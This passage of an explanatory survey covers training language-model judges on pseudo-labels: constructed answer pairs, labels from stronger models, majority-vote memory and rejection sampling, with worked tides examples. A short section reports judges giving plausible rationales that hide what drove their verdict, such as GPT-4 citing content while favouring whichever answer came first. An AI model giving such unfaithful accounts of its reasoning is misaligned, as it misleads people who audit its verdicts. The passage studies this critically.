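# Training language-model judges to give reasons with pseudo-labels, and the risk that they confirm their own errors

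## Language-model judges, their reasons and pseudo-labels

A language-model judge is a language model that grades answers from other language models. Given a question and one or more answers, it produces a verdict, which is a score or a choice of the better answer, and usually a rationale, the text that supports the verdict. Judges spread because human grading is slow and costly. Older automatic metrics mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is little help when a question has many good answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists graders, critics, verifiers and reward models among the roles that judges fill.

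Training a judge to write good rationales requires examples, and people have written few. Developers therefore use a model or an automatic procedure to produce the verdicts in the training data, the rationales, or both. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels. They are cheap and often effective. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) raised a judge's accuracy on a standard test from 75.4% to 88.3% with no human verdicts in the training loop. But a judge that learns from its own output can become more confident in its errors, and a judge that writes convincing reasons may not have used them to reach its verdict.

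### What goes in and what comes out

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. The judge typically gives a score when there is one candidate and picks the better one when there are two.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for pairwise and single-answer judging in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and later work reused them. With the pairwise prompt, the judge sees a question and two answers, A and B, then writes a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. With the single-answer prompt, it writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging can require many comparisons, since 20 models make 190 pairs for every question. Single-answer judging needs only one rating per model for each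 question, but the scores can miss small differences between two answers and tend to shift more when a developer changes the judge model.

Suppose a judge must choose between two answers to the question "Why is there a high tide on the side of the Earth facing away from the Moon?" Answer A is that the Moon's pull weakens with distance, so it accelerates the body of the Earth slightly more than the water on the far side, and that water lags behind as a bulge. Answer B is that the Moon pulls hardest on the nearest water, which heaps up beneath the Moon. Answer B is clear and broadly right, but it explains the high tide on the side facing the Moon. The correct verdict is A, and a sound rationale would include the fact that B explains the wrong bulge.

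Language-model judges often change their verdict when the order of the answers in the prompt is swapped, which researchers call position bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of their opening questions twice, then showed each pair of similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. These models date from 2023, and the test was deliberately hard, since even people can barely tell some of the pairs apart. Training alone does not remove the bias. The judge that Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained in 2024 scored 91.1% when the better answer always came second and 85.5% when it always came first. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

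### What judges and their rationales are for

One use of language-model judges is to evaluate other models. Many public leaderboards rank models by the verdicts of a single fixed judge, so the judge's errors affect the ranking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared raw verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and found that the verdicts can put models in the wrong order. It proposes a statistical correction that needs a small set of human-labelled comparisons.

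The other use is training. A reward model scores the answers of a model under training, and an optimiser then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the conventional kind, which outputs only a number r for each answer. Developers fit it to human choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

p(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

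A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance that a person would choose A. A judge can do the same job by writing out its assessment, so *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats judges as a form of generative reward model. An error does more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because the next model learns from it.

Developers want rationales partly to audit verdicts. A reader of the judgement on the tides pair can check whether it mentions that B deals with the wrong side of the Earth. Zheng and colleagues list this explainability as one of the two main benefits of judges, along with scale.

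Judges can also reach better verdicts when they write out their working. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders. Under the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first, and to 3 when the prompt included, as a reference, a solution it had produced independently. The sample is tiny, but the ordinary prompt already asked for a short explanation, so the gain came from the particular kind of working rather than from simply giving reasons.

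Rationales also serve as criticism. The comment "this explains the near-side tide" gives the writer of answer B something to fix, which a score of 4 out of 10 does not. Gu, Jiang and colleagues describe a system called Reflexion that feeds written comments on a failed attempt into the next attempt.

### Instruction tuning and its loss

Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on instructions paired with the responses it should give. Gu, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Instructions with Unlabeled Data for Zero-Shot Cross-Task Generalization*, describe its original purpose: a model that has practised many tasks in instruction form can carry out new ones from a description alone. For a judge, the instruction is the judging prompt with the question x and the answers A and B filled in, and the response is a complete judgement j, rationale and verdict together. Training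 minimises

L = − Σₜ log p(jₜ | x, A, B, j₁ … jₜ₋₁)

where jₜ is the t-th token of the judgement, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to each token of the example judgement, given everything before it. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues apply it to the judgement tokens only. The question and answers still shape the prediction, but the judge gets no practice in writing them, which is just as well when one answer in each pair is bad on purpose.

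If the rationale has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, 200 of the 201 terms in the formula concern the rationale, so the judge is trained mostly on the wording of reasons. The loss measures resemblance to the example, not whether the rationale is true or led to the verdict.

The order of the two parts matters too. With r for the rationale and v for the verdict, a judgement that puts its reasons first has the probability

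p(r | x, A, B) × p(v | x, A, B, r)

and a judgement that puts its verdict first has the probability

p(v | x, A, B) × p(r | x, A, B, v).

A rationale r can influence the verdict v only if the model writes r first, so that r is part of the input when it computes v. Even then, r may have no effect, because the input also includes A and B, and the model may choose v from them alone. Experiments that add an irrelevant cue to the prompt and observe both the verdict and the rationale can help show whether the rationale affected the verdict.

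### Pseudo-labels

The term "pseudo-label" comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) traces the basic method, self-training, to papers by Scudder in 1965 and McLachlan in 1975, and the name "pseudo-label" to Lee in 2013. A developer trains a classifier on the labelled data and uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled data. These labels are "pseudo" because they are only presumed correct. *Self-Training*, a 2022 survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, describes a version in which the developer keeps the predictions that clear a confidence threshold, adds them to the training set and trains again.

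*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines the training loss as −Σ ỹ · log h(x), summed over all examples. Here h(x) is the model's predicted probabilities, and ỹ is the true label y if the example has one and a pseudo-label otherwise. The loss does not treat pseudo-labels as less certain than true labels, so a wrong pseudo-label influences training as much as a right one. This is why the model can end up confirming its own errors.

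Gu, Ke and colleagues brought pseudo-labels into instruction tuning, using simple rules instead of a classifier to produce the labels. For instance, their program replaced a word with its antonym to get two sentences that differ in meaning. A 700-million-parameter model tuned only on such data averaged 49.6% on unfamiliar tasks, against 43.0% without tuning. The label for the tides pair, "A is better", also follows from how the pair was made. To produce the worse answer, a developer can have a model write a similar but different question and answer that instead, as Wang, Kulikov and colleagues do.

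A training example for a language-model judge has two labels, the verdict and the rationale, and either can be a pseudo-label. People can supply both. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues had more than 6,400 annotators compare answers and justify each choice in only one or two sentences. In their main experiments, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues combined model-written rationales with verdicts known from how the answer pairs were constructed. They also tried model-written rationales with human verdicts. Other judges learn from judgements that GPT-4 wrote in full. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), many of the most automated schemes still start from a model trained with human supervision or from prompts that people wrote.

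The verdict is easier to check than the rationale. A developer can compare a sampled verdict with the one known from how the pair was built and throw out mismatches. But building the tides pair doesn't produce a reference rationale, so the filter keeps both "A is better because it is more detailed" and "A is better because B explains the wrong bulge".

### Plausible and faithful rationales

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. It warns that a system trained on example explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful. Much the same applies to an instruction-tuned judge. As *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility, an explanation can be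 plausible even when the model's verdict is wrong.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, shown in both orders. Each time it chose the answer shown first and called it more detailed, citing advice on dress and language in one order and advice on titles and eye contact in the other. The chosen answers did contain the advice cited, but neither rationale mentioned the order, which was the only thing that had changed. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a sensible-looking rationale can leave out what changed the verdict.

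A faithful rationale can still reflect poor judgement. If a judge picks answer A on the tides question because A is longer, and says so in its rationale, the rationale is faithful even though length is a poor reason to prefer an answer.

Human rationales are not a fully reliable standard. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, also includes annotators' written justifications. Its paper reports that 90.1% of them mention considerations close to the dataset's own quality criteria, while 5.9% mention style and 1.4% mention agreement with the user's prompt, and presents this as a sign that the guidelines worked. They may have worked, but the count covers only what annotators wrote down, and style may have swayed people who never mentioned it.

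The best-known figure in favour of language-model judges comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when ties were left out, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. They define agreement as the chance that a randomly chosen judge of one type and a randomly chosen judge of another give the same verdict on a random question. Because this calculation uses only verdicts, the 85% would be the same if every rationale were gibberish, so it measures neither the plausibility nor the faithfulness of the judge's reasons. The same study also gives a rough measure of plausibility. When labellers who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its judgement, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. These figures don't show whether GPT-4 corrected the labellers' mistakes or persuaded them to accept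 its own.

### The test sets

The standard test sets for judges and reward models mostly score verdicts or numerical scores as well, and leave the rationale out.

- **RewardBench** asks which of two answers is better in ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning; some of its rejected answers, like answer B on the tides, suit a different question. Its successor, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts and mostly asks for the one right answer among four, so that guessing earns 25%.
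- **HelpSteer** is a series of human-labelled datasets that serve for training as well as testing. *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024) rate single answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the two "Preference" sets add choices between answers.
- **PPE**, or Preference Proxy Evaluations, by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, joins 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena to a set of answers whose correctness a program can check.
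- **JudgeBench** pairs a correct and an incorrect answer that the same model wrote to a hard question. It began with 350 such pairs, shows each in both orders, and counts contradictory verdicts as errors.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still uses RewardBench 2, PPE and JudgeBench as its benchmarks. The original RewardBench has become less useful. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted that the best models exceeded 95% on it by 2025, and that GPT-4 had decided which answer was right in part of the harder chat section, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. RewardBench 2 also relies partly on labels from language models. In its factuality section, which contains 475 of the 1,865 prompts, an answer counts as accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agree that it is. A judge trained on pseudo-labels may therefore be tested partly on pseudo-labels, and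 its score will not reveal errors that both sets of labels share.

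## Where the verdict labels come from when no human supplies them

If nobody marks which of two answers is better, a developer can take the verdict label from how the answers were produced, from a stronger model, from scores given by the model being trained, or from a majority of that model's own votes. These sources are listed in order of how much the label depends on the model that will learn from it. The label's errors follow the same order, from those caused by the rule for building answer pairs to those caused by the model's own mistakes.

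### Constructed labels

A constructed label follows from how a developer produced the answers. The best-known early example is the Self-Taught Evaluator, which Wang, Kulikov and colleagues built at Meta in 2024. Its models are long outdated, but newer systems still construct labels on the same principle. For the tides question, the recipe runs as follows:

1. A language model answers the original question, "Why is there a high tide on the side of the Earth facing away from the Moon?" This gives answer A, about the water that lags behind.
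2. The model writes a question that is closely related but doesn't mean the same, such as "Why is there a high tide on the side of the Earth facing the Moon?"
3. It answers the new question as well as it can. This gives answer B, about the water that heaps up beneath the Moon.
4. The developer throws the new question away and files B as the losing answer to the original one.

A program then puts the two answers in random order, so the judge can't learn that the winner always comes first.

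Answer B is competently written but answers a different question. Wang and colleagues also tried simply asking the model for a bad answer to the original question. A judge trained on those pairs scored 80.7% on RewardBench, against 83.8% with altered questions. They don't explain the difference, but a model told to write badly probably includes obvious signs of it, which a judge can learn to spot instead of evaluating the answer.

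The questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Mixtral, an open-weight model, sorted them by type, and the team kept 20,582 that it classed as reasoning. Mixtral also wrote both answers to each question. For every pair of answers, the team sampled 15 judgements, kept one at random from those whose verdict matched the constructed label, and dropped the pair if none did. They trained the judge for five rounds, starting each time from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct rather than from the previous judge. Mixtral wrote the judgements for the first round, and the latest version of the judge wrote them for each round after that.

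The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in per cent. For comparison, it includes a judge that the team trained the same way on human labels from HelpSteer2.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed labels, five rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

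The judge's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9% over the same five rounds, after dipping to 77.5% in the fourth. The gain was small partly because there was little room to improve. GPT-4 scored 79.1% on the same test, and human experts agree with one another only about 81% of the time. On the human ratings in HelpSteer2, where the judge started lower, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

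The RewardBench result may also overstate how well the method works. The largest gain, 25 points, came in the harder chat section, where some rejected answers suit a different question, as the losing answers in the training pairs do. This similarity can't fully explain the result, though. When the team applied the same recipe to coding questions, one round of training left the harder chat score at 55.9%, below the untrained model's. The choice of questions evidently mattered as much as the method of producing the losing answers.

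#### How a constructed label can be wrong

The label "A beats B" is true only if A answers the original question well and B does not, and neither is certain. Suppose the model had altered the tides question to "Why are there two high tides a day?" A good answer would describe both bulges, so it would also answer the original question. If the model had also gotten the physics wrong in its first answer, the label would be backwards. The method doesn't check the first answer, so the label can favor a wrong answer when the question is too hard for the answering model.

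A training example printed in the paper comes close to this. The question asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers use the same formula, in nearly the same words, and reach 35%. Both get full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, but the judgement picks A on the grounds that "percentage difference" is a more specific term than B's "percentage calculation". The answers don't differ in substance, but the format requires a winner, so a judge trained on many such examples gets practice in inventing distinctions.

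Dropping pairs for which no sampled verdict matches the label removes few of these cases. Suppose the judge correctly rejects the label on a mislabelled pair 90% of the time. If the 15 samples are independent, the chance that at least one matches the false label, which is enough to keep the pair, is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%.

In *CASTLE*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often people accept constructed labels. They needed training data for an Airbnb search system that takes requests in ordinary language and that no customer had used yet. They built their examples in the reverse order, starting with two listings from a past search, one that the guest booked and one that drew less interest, and having a language model write a request that the booked listing fits better. In the tides example, this would mean starting with answers A and B and writing a question that A answers better. Three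 annotators checked 200 examples and agreed with 91% to 93% of the labels. They disagreed with 3% to 6% and found the request too vague to decide in the rest.

Wei and colleagues argue that a constructed label can't be incorrect because the model writes the request to fit it, but this holds only if the request does fit. Their human check of 200 examples doesn't establish how often the model fails, because a language-model judge had assigned some of the labels. Their comparison with GPT models is more useful. These models agreed with 98.8% to 99.4% of labels on requests that a GPT model had written, and Wei and colleagues attribute the high agreement to self-preference. A developer who checks constructed labels with a model from the family that produced the data will probably overestimate their accuracy.

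#### What constructed labels leave out

The two answers in a constructed pair differ in whatever way the construction varies them. When one answer is written for an altered question, they differ in relevance, so the judge learns from many examples to mark down fluent answers to the wrong question. It gets no labelled examples of ties, of accurate answers padded to twice their useful length, or of two relevant answers where one makes a mistake in the fourth step of a calculation.

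The reasoning column in the table fits this account. Every training question came from the reasoning category, yet the reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points over five rounds, while human labels raised it to between 85% and 88%. Wang and colleagues also built pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, by matching a solution that reached the right result with one that did not. One round of training on these pairs raised the reasoning score to 83.0%, compared with 81.6% for one round on altered questions, and left the score for harder chat unchanged. The mathematics pairs also raised the safety score by ten points, although the problems are unrelated to safety, so judges do learn something beyond the contrast in their pairs.

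The Airbnb team lists the kinds of requests that its method of constructing examples misses. Guests ask for a place that is "romantic but also good for remote work", but two listings from the same search seldom differ clearly on both. They type a single word such as "cabin", whereas a model that has just read two detailed listings writes something longer. They also ask for "dreamy and cozy", which no field in the listing records. Adding more data of the same kind eventually brought little improvement. One of the models that Wei and colleagues trained to rank listings went from 75.5% accuracy with 1,000 constructed examples to 86.9% with 5,000, stayed there at 20,000, and reached 88.4% at 50,000. Because the test examples came from the same generator, these figures don't measure accuracy on the requests that the generator fails to produce.

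### Labels from a stronger model

A stronger model can label any pair of answers, including two relevant answers that differ only in accuracy, but a judge trained on its labels also learns its mistakes. *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) used labels from GPT-4 to train a judge with six billion parameters. To make the labels more reliable, people first checked GPT-4's own answer to each question and corrected it where necessary. GPT-4 then used the corrected answer as a reference to score other models' answers, and explained each score.

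Ke and colleagues then wanted verdicts on pairs of answers without a reference, since a judge in use rarely has one. They had GPT-4 derive each verdict in two ways. In the first, it compared the two scored answers, then rewrote the comparison to leave out the reference. In the second, it removed the reference from each assessment before making the comparison. The team kept a pair only if both methods gave the same winner, which removed 7.7% of the data. When they skipped this check, the trained judge's agreement with human choices fell from 58.8% to 57.4% on pairs without a reference, and from 70.6% to 66.1% on pairs with one.

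Both routes start from the same scores, so if GPT-4 had scored answer B on the tides too high, both would have repeated the error and agreed with each other. The student also did worse than its teacher on these pairs, where GPT-4 reached 70.3% without a reference.

### Scores from the model under training

Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, did without a teacher's scores. Their method, Self-J, has a model answer 30,000 questions and then grade its own answers from 1 to 10. The grading prompt includes a reference answer, which turns the task into a comparison. Ye and Ng also convert both texts to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how closely the two lists point in the same direction. They rescale this similarity to run from 1 to 10 as well. The label is a weighted average,

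z = α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂

where z₁ is the model's own grade and z₂ the similarity. The similarity is there to dampen errors in the grade, but it has errors of its own. Answer B on the tides shares most of its vocabulary with a correct answer: Moon, pull, water, bulge. If the model gave B a 4, the similarity came out at 8 and α were 0.5, the label would be 6.

A judge in use has no reference, so Ye and Ng train it to do without one. For each example the judge predicts the score twice, once with the reference in the prompt and once without. With x for the question, a for the answer and ref for the reference, the loss for one example is

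L = − log p(z | x, a, ref) − β log p(z | x, a) + γ KL[ p(z | x, a) ‖ p(z | x, a, ref) ]

The first two terms reward both predictions for matching the label. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions give the same probabilities to all ten scores and grows as those probabilities diverge. Ye and Ng let this term adjust only the prediction made without the reference, so it pulls that prediction towards the better informed one. They set β to 2 and γ to 0.3. The finished judge outputs a number and no rationale.

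Despite the "self" in its name, the method relies partly on GPT-4, which wrote the reference answers, scored the 150 examples on which Ye and Ng tuned α, and supplied the ratings against which they tested the result. Their judges ranked 95 models much as GPT-4 did, with a rank correlation of 0.63, which shows agreement with GPT-4 but is little evidence of agreement with people. Before training, Ye and Ng adjust the scores so that each value from 1 to 10 is equally common. Each label therefore records where an answer ranks among the model's other answers, so a good answer can get a 2 if the model answers nearly everything well.

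The reference answer matters because many models can't label reliably without one. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, August 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers from three preference datasets. The models chose the better answer in each pair using a written rubric but no reference answer. The table shows the percentage of each model's choices that matched the dataset's label, where random guessing would average 50%.

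| Dataset | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 63.4 | 71.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 47.2 |

The two smallest models, with about a billion parameters or fewer, scored at about chance. Automatic prompt tuning changed the smallest model's score by no more than 0.2 points on any dataset. The larger models do well on Nectar, but GPT-4 supplied the labels in Nectar and UltraFeedback, so a high score on either shows agreement with GPT-4. People labelled HH-RLHF, which pairs more and less helpful or harmless answers, and all five models scored within three points of chance on it. Annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time, so these labels are noisy, but a model that shared the annotators' preferences should still have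 scored well above 50%.

Small models do hold some of the missing information. Galatolo and Beloucif recorded each model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it reads) and used 500 labelled pairs to fit a linear classifier to them. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the classifier matched 57.7% of the labels in HH-RLHF, 75.3% in Nectar and 62.1% in UltraFeedback. The model's written verdicts on the same data were useless. A developer with a few hundred human labels may therefore get better pseudo-labels from a small model's activations than from its stated choices, but these labels come without reasons.

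### Majority votes

A model that judges the same pair several times often contradicts itself, and the majority verdict is usually more accurate than a single one. Plain voting uses that majority as the label and rewards each sampled judgement that agrees with it. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Baidu, adds a memory of earlier labels and a reward for similar reasoning.

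Write y = −1 for a verdict that the first answer is better and y = +1 for a verdict that the second is. In training round n, the judge produces K judgements of a pair, eight in the experiments. The current vote is their mean:

s_now = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K) / K

The memory is the mean of all the labels that the pair has received so far, starting with the label ŷ⁽⁰⁾ from the untrained model:

s_memory = mean of ŷ⁽⁰⁾, ŷ⁽¹⁾, …, ŷ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

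The new label is the sign of the sum:

ŷ⁽ⁿ⁾ = sign(s_now + s_memory)

A judgement scores +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the sum is zero, the pair scores nothing that round. A judgement that breaks the required format loses 5 points.

In the paper's worked example, the current vote is −0.2, as if six in ten judgements had favoured the first answer. The memory is +0.5, as if three of four earlier labels had favoured the second. They add up to +0.3, so the label is +1, which means the second answer wins. Training then penalises each judgement in the current majority by one point and rewards those in the minority.

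Whether this is an improvement depends on which side was right. Suppose the example is the tides pair, with answer A first. The judge has just begun to lean towards the correct answer, but its past labels overrule it. If A had come second, the same arithmetic would have protected the judge from a mistake. The memory makes labels steadier, and Liang and colleagues assume that steadier labels are more often correct. An established label can be hard to change. If a pair has received the same label in every round, the memory stands at +1 or −1, and even a unanimous vote the other way only brings the sum to zero, so the label can't switch until the following round at the earliest.

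Finally, a separate model converts each critique, the paper's name for a rationale, to an embedding, and a program ranks the critiques by how closely they resemble the others for the same pair. A judgement earns a bonus of 0.1 if its verdict matches the label and its critique is near the top of this ranking.

The bonus rewards agreement, regardless of truth. Suppose the label for the tides pair is A, which is correct, and the judge writes five critiques praising A as more detailed and one pointing out that B explains the wrong bulge. Only the last gives a sound reason, but it is the least likely to get the bonus. The bonus is only 0.1, but it can still determine what the judge learns. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for training, compares the rewards of judgements sampled for the same pair. When all eight verdicts match the label, they all get the same +1, and only the bonus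 distinguishes them. On those pairs, the judge learns only to write critiques that resemble one another.

Liang and colleagues report the following averages over five test sets for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 72.5 |
| Plain voting | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2 |
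| ConsistRM | 73.5 |

The memory appears to matter most. Without it, the average fell to 70.4%, below the untrained model, even with the bonus. Liang and colleagues attribute the weak result of plain voting to labels that grow more biased late in training. With the memory, the share of labels matching human ones rose from 80% at the start to 91.5% after 320 training steps. Agreement among critiques also worked better than confidence as the basis for the bonus. In tests with a four-billion-parameter model, basing the bonus on the probability that the model gave to its own words lowered the average on two test sets from 68.2% to between 65.4% and 65.5%.

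These differences are a point or two, and the training that used no human labels in its rewards still relied on them to select its data. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which has human labels. Before training, the team used those labels to remove every pair that the untrained model judged correctly in all eight attempts, which left 12,098 pairs for Qwen3-8B. A developer with no human labels could not repeat that step, and might spend much of the training on pairs that the judge already gets right.

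### Verdicts that survive a swap

Position bias affects pseudo-labels too, whether they come from a teacher or from the judge itself. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which lets the developer filter the training data by discarding any pair on which the winner changes.

In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied this filter to computer-generated music. They had Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio, compare 129,545 pairs of clips for musical quality and for fit to the user's request. The order of the clips affected the verdicts. One set of clips won 52.0% of the comparisons for musical quality when it came first and 59.3% when it came second. The filter kept 114,694 verdicts on quality and 117,828 on fit. About 110,000 pairs passed on both.

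The filter works well against a model that always favours the same position, because its verdict changes on every pair when the answers are swapped. It is weaker against a model that guesses at random, which will pick the same winner twice on half the pairs. It does nothing about errors unrelated to order. A judge that favours long answers will choose the longer one in either position. A judge that doesn't understand tides and chooses a wrong answer for its clarity will choose it both times, and the filter will keep the wrong label.

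Consistent errors like these can be common. On 500 test pairs with human labels, Qwen3-Omni repeated its own verdict on musical quality 94.4% of the time when asked again, but matched the human choice only 60.4% of the time. Some of the mismatch reflects differences in taste, since new human annotators matched the original labels only 75.2% of the time. But if accuracy was the same on the training pairs, nearly a third of the quality labels left after filtering would contradict the human choice, even if every quality verdict the filter removed was wrong. Qwen3-Omni also gave the same winner for quality and for fit in 91% of pairs, compared with about 81% for people. It seems to have based both verdicts on one overall impression, which swapping the clips would not change.

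Some errors will get through, so a developer can also treat the labels as less certain during training. Ma and colleagues did this with label smoothing, replacing each label of 1 or 0 with 0.9 or 0.1 when they trained a small scoring model on the filtered pairs. They then trained it further on human labels. Its final accuracy was 77.8% for musical quality and 74.0% for fit, compared with 75.2% and 71.0% without smoothing. Training on the human labels alone gave 75.0% and 69.3%, so without smoothing, more than 100,000 pseudo-labels raised accuracy on musical quality by only 0.2 percentage points.

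## How the rationales are written and selected

A verdict label such as "A is better" contains no reasons, so developers need another source for the rationale. One method is to sample judgements from a model and keep those whose verdict matches the label. Another is to tell a model the label and ask for a justification. A third is to train the judge on pairs of judgements that reach opposite verdicts.

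These methods grew out of research on tasks that had known answers but no written reasoning. *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) covers text classification with only 100 labelled documents per class. The rationales were highlighted words in each document that supported its label. A teacher model predicted labels and highlights for unlabelled documents, and a student model learned to reproduce both. The student also had to predict the teacher's label from the highlighted words alone, with the rest of the document masked. Bhat and colleagues call this sufficiency. The full method raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 61 to 66 across five tasks.

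Written reasoning can introduce false claims, unlike a highlight, which contains only words from the document. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on its own written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for a question and gives an answer. If the answer is correct, the reasoning goes into the training set. If not, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes new reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on all the successful reasoning with the hints removed, and the cycle repeats. By 2023, other groups were using large models to write reasoning and training small models on it. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work.

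Methods for training judges use both of STaR's steps, but checking the final answer is much less informative for a judge. A judge choosing between two answers will pick the right one about half the time even when its reasons are faulty, whereas faulty working in a long multiplication rarely produces the right number.

### Sampling until the verdict matches

Rejection sampling means drawing several judgements of the same pair and discarding those with the wrong verdict, as the Self-Taught Evaluator does with its 15 samples. The filter compares only verdicts, so it keeps weak reasons along with sound ones. On the tides pair, it would even keep a false reason, such as "B is wrong to say that the Moon attracts water", if the judgement ended in a vote for A. It would also reject a judgement that spotted the error about the bulge but then named B by mistake.

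Wrong labels get through easily too. With 15 samples, a false label that the judge rejects 90% of the time still survives in 79% of cases. If the judge is right only 80% of the time on such a pair, the chance that at least one of the 15 independent samples matches the false label is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.9648

or about 96%. On average, three of the 15 match, and the developer keeps one of them. Had the label been correct, about 12 would have matched, and the developer would still have kept one. The two pairs then count equally in training, although the samples gave good reason to doubt the first.

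If the developer kept a pair only when at least eight of the 15 judgements matched the label, the false label would survive just 0.4% of the time. But this stricter rule would also discard nearly every pair on which the label is right and the judge is usually wrong, and the judge has most to learn from those pairs. Few judgements match the label in either case, so the developer can't distinguish the two from the counts alone.

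The 96% applies to a single pair, but a judge's accuracy can vary widely between pairs. A judge that averages 80% could be right every time on half of the mislabelled pairs and 60% of the time on the rest. Only about half of the false labels would then survive the filter, because the judge's answers would never match the false labels in the first group.

Human labels reduce this problem, but the reasons themselves still go unchecked. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the unrecorded reasoning, which they call thinking traces, behind human ratings of stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. For each item, a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b) wrote 16 traces, each ending in a rating, and the team kept the first whose rating matched the human one. They argue that such a trace is more likely to resemble the rater's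 reasoning, but they don't claim that it must. The test is easy to pass, since a model choosing ratings at random on a five-point scale would have a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 tries.

Zhang and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on the DeepSeek traces. The table shows how well its ratings agreed with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

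| Rating task | Untrained | Trained on ratings only | Trained on traces and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of stories | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| Engagement of stories | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

The traces helped on average, but on story engagement they nearly eliminated the agreement. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a shortage of good examples was the cause. Engagement also depends on the reader's response, so a model can probably produce a reason for almost any rating.

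The model trained only on ratings also had to answer without reasoning first, which is a handicap for a model built to reason. Some of the gap between it and the model trained on inferred traces may therefore come from reasoning at test time rather than from what the second model learned from the traces.

The traces can also be used without any training. Zhang and colleagues had a language model summarise them into a more explicit rating guide, then gave the guide to four large models. Average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361.

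### Justifying a known verdict

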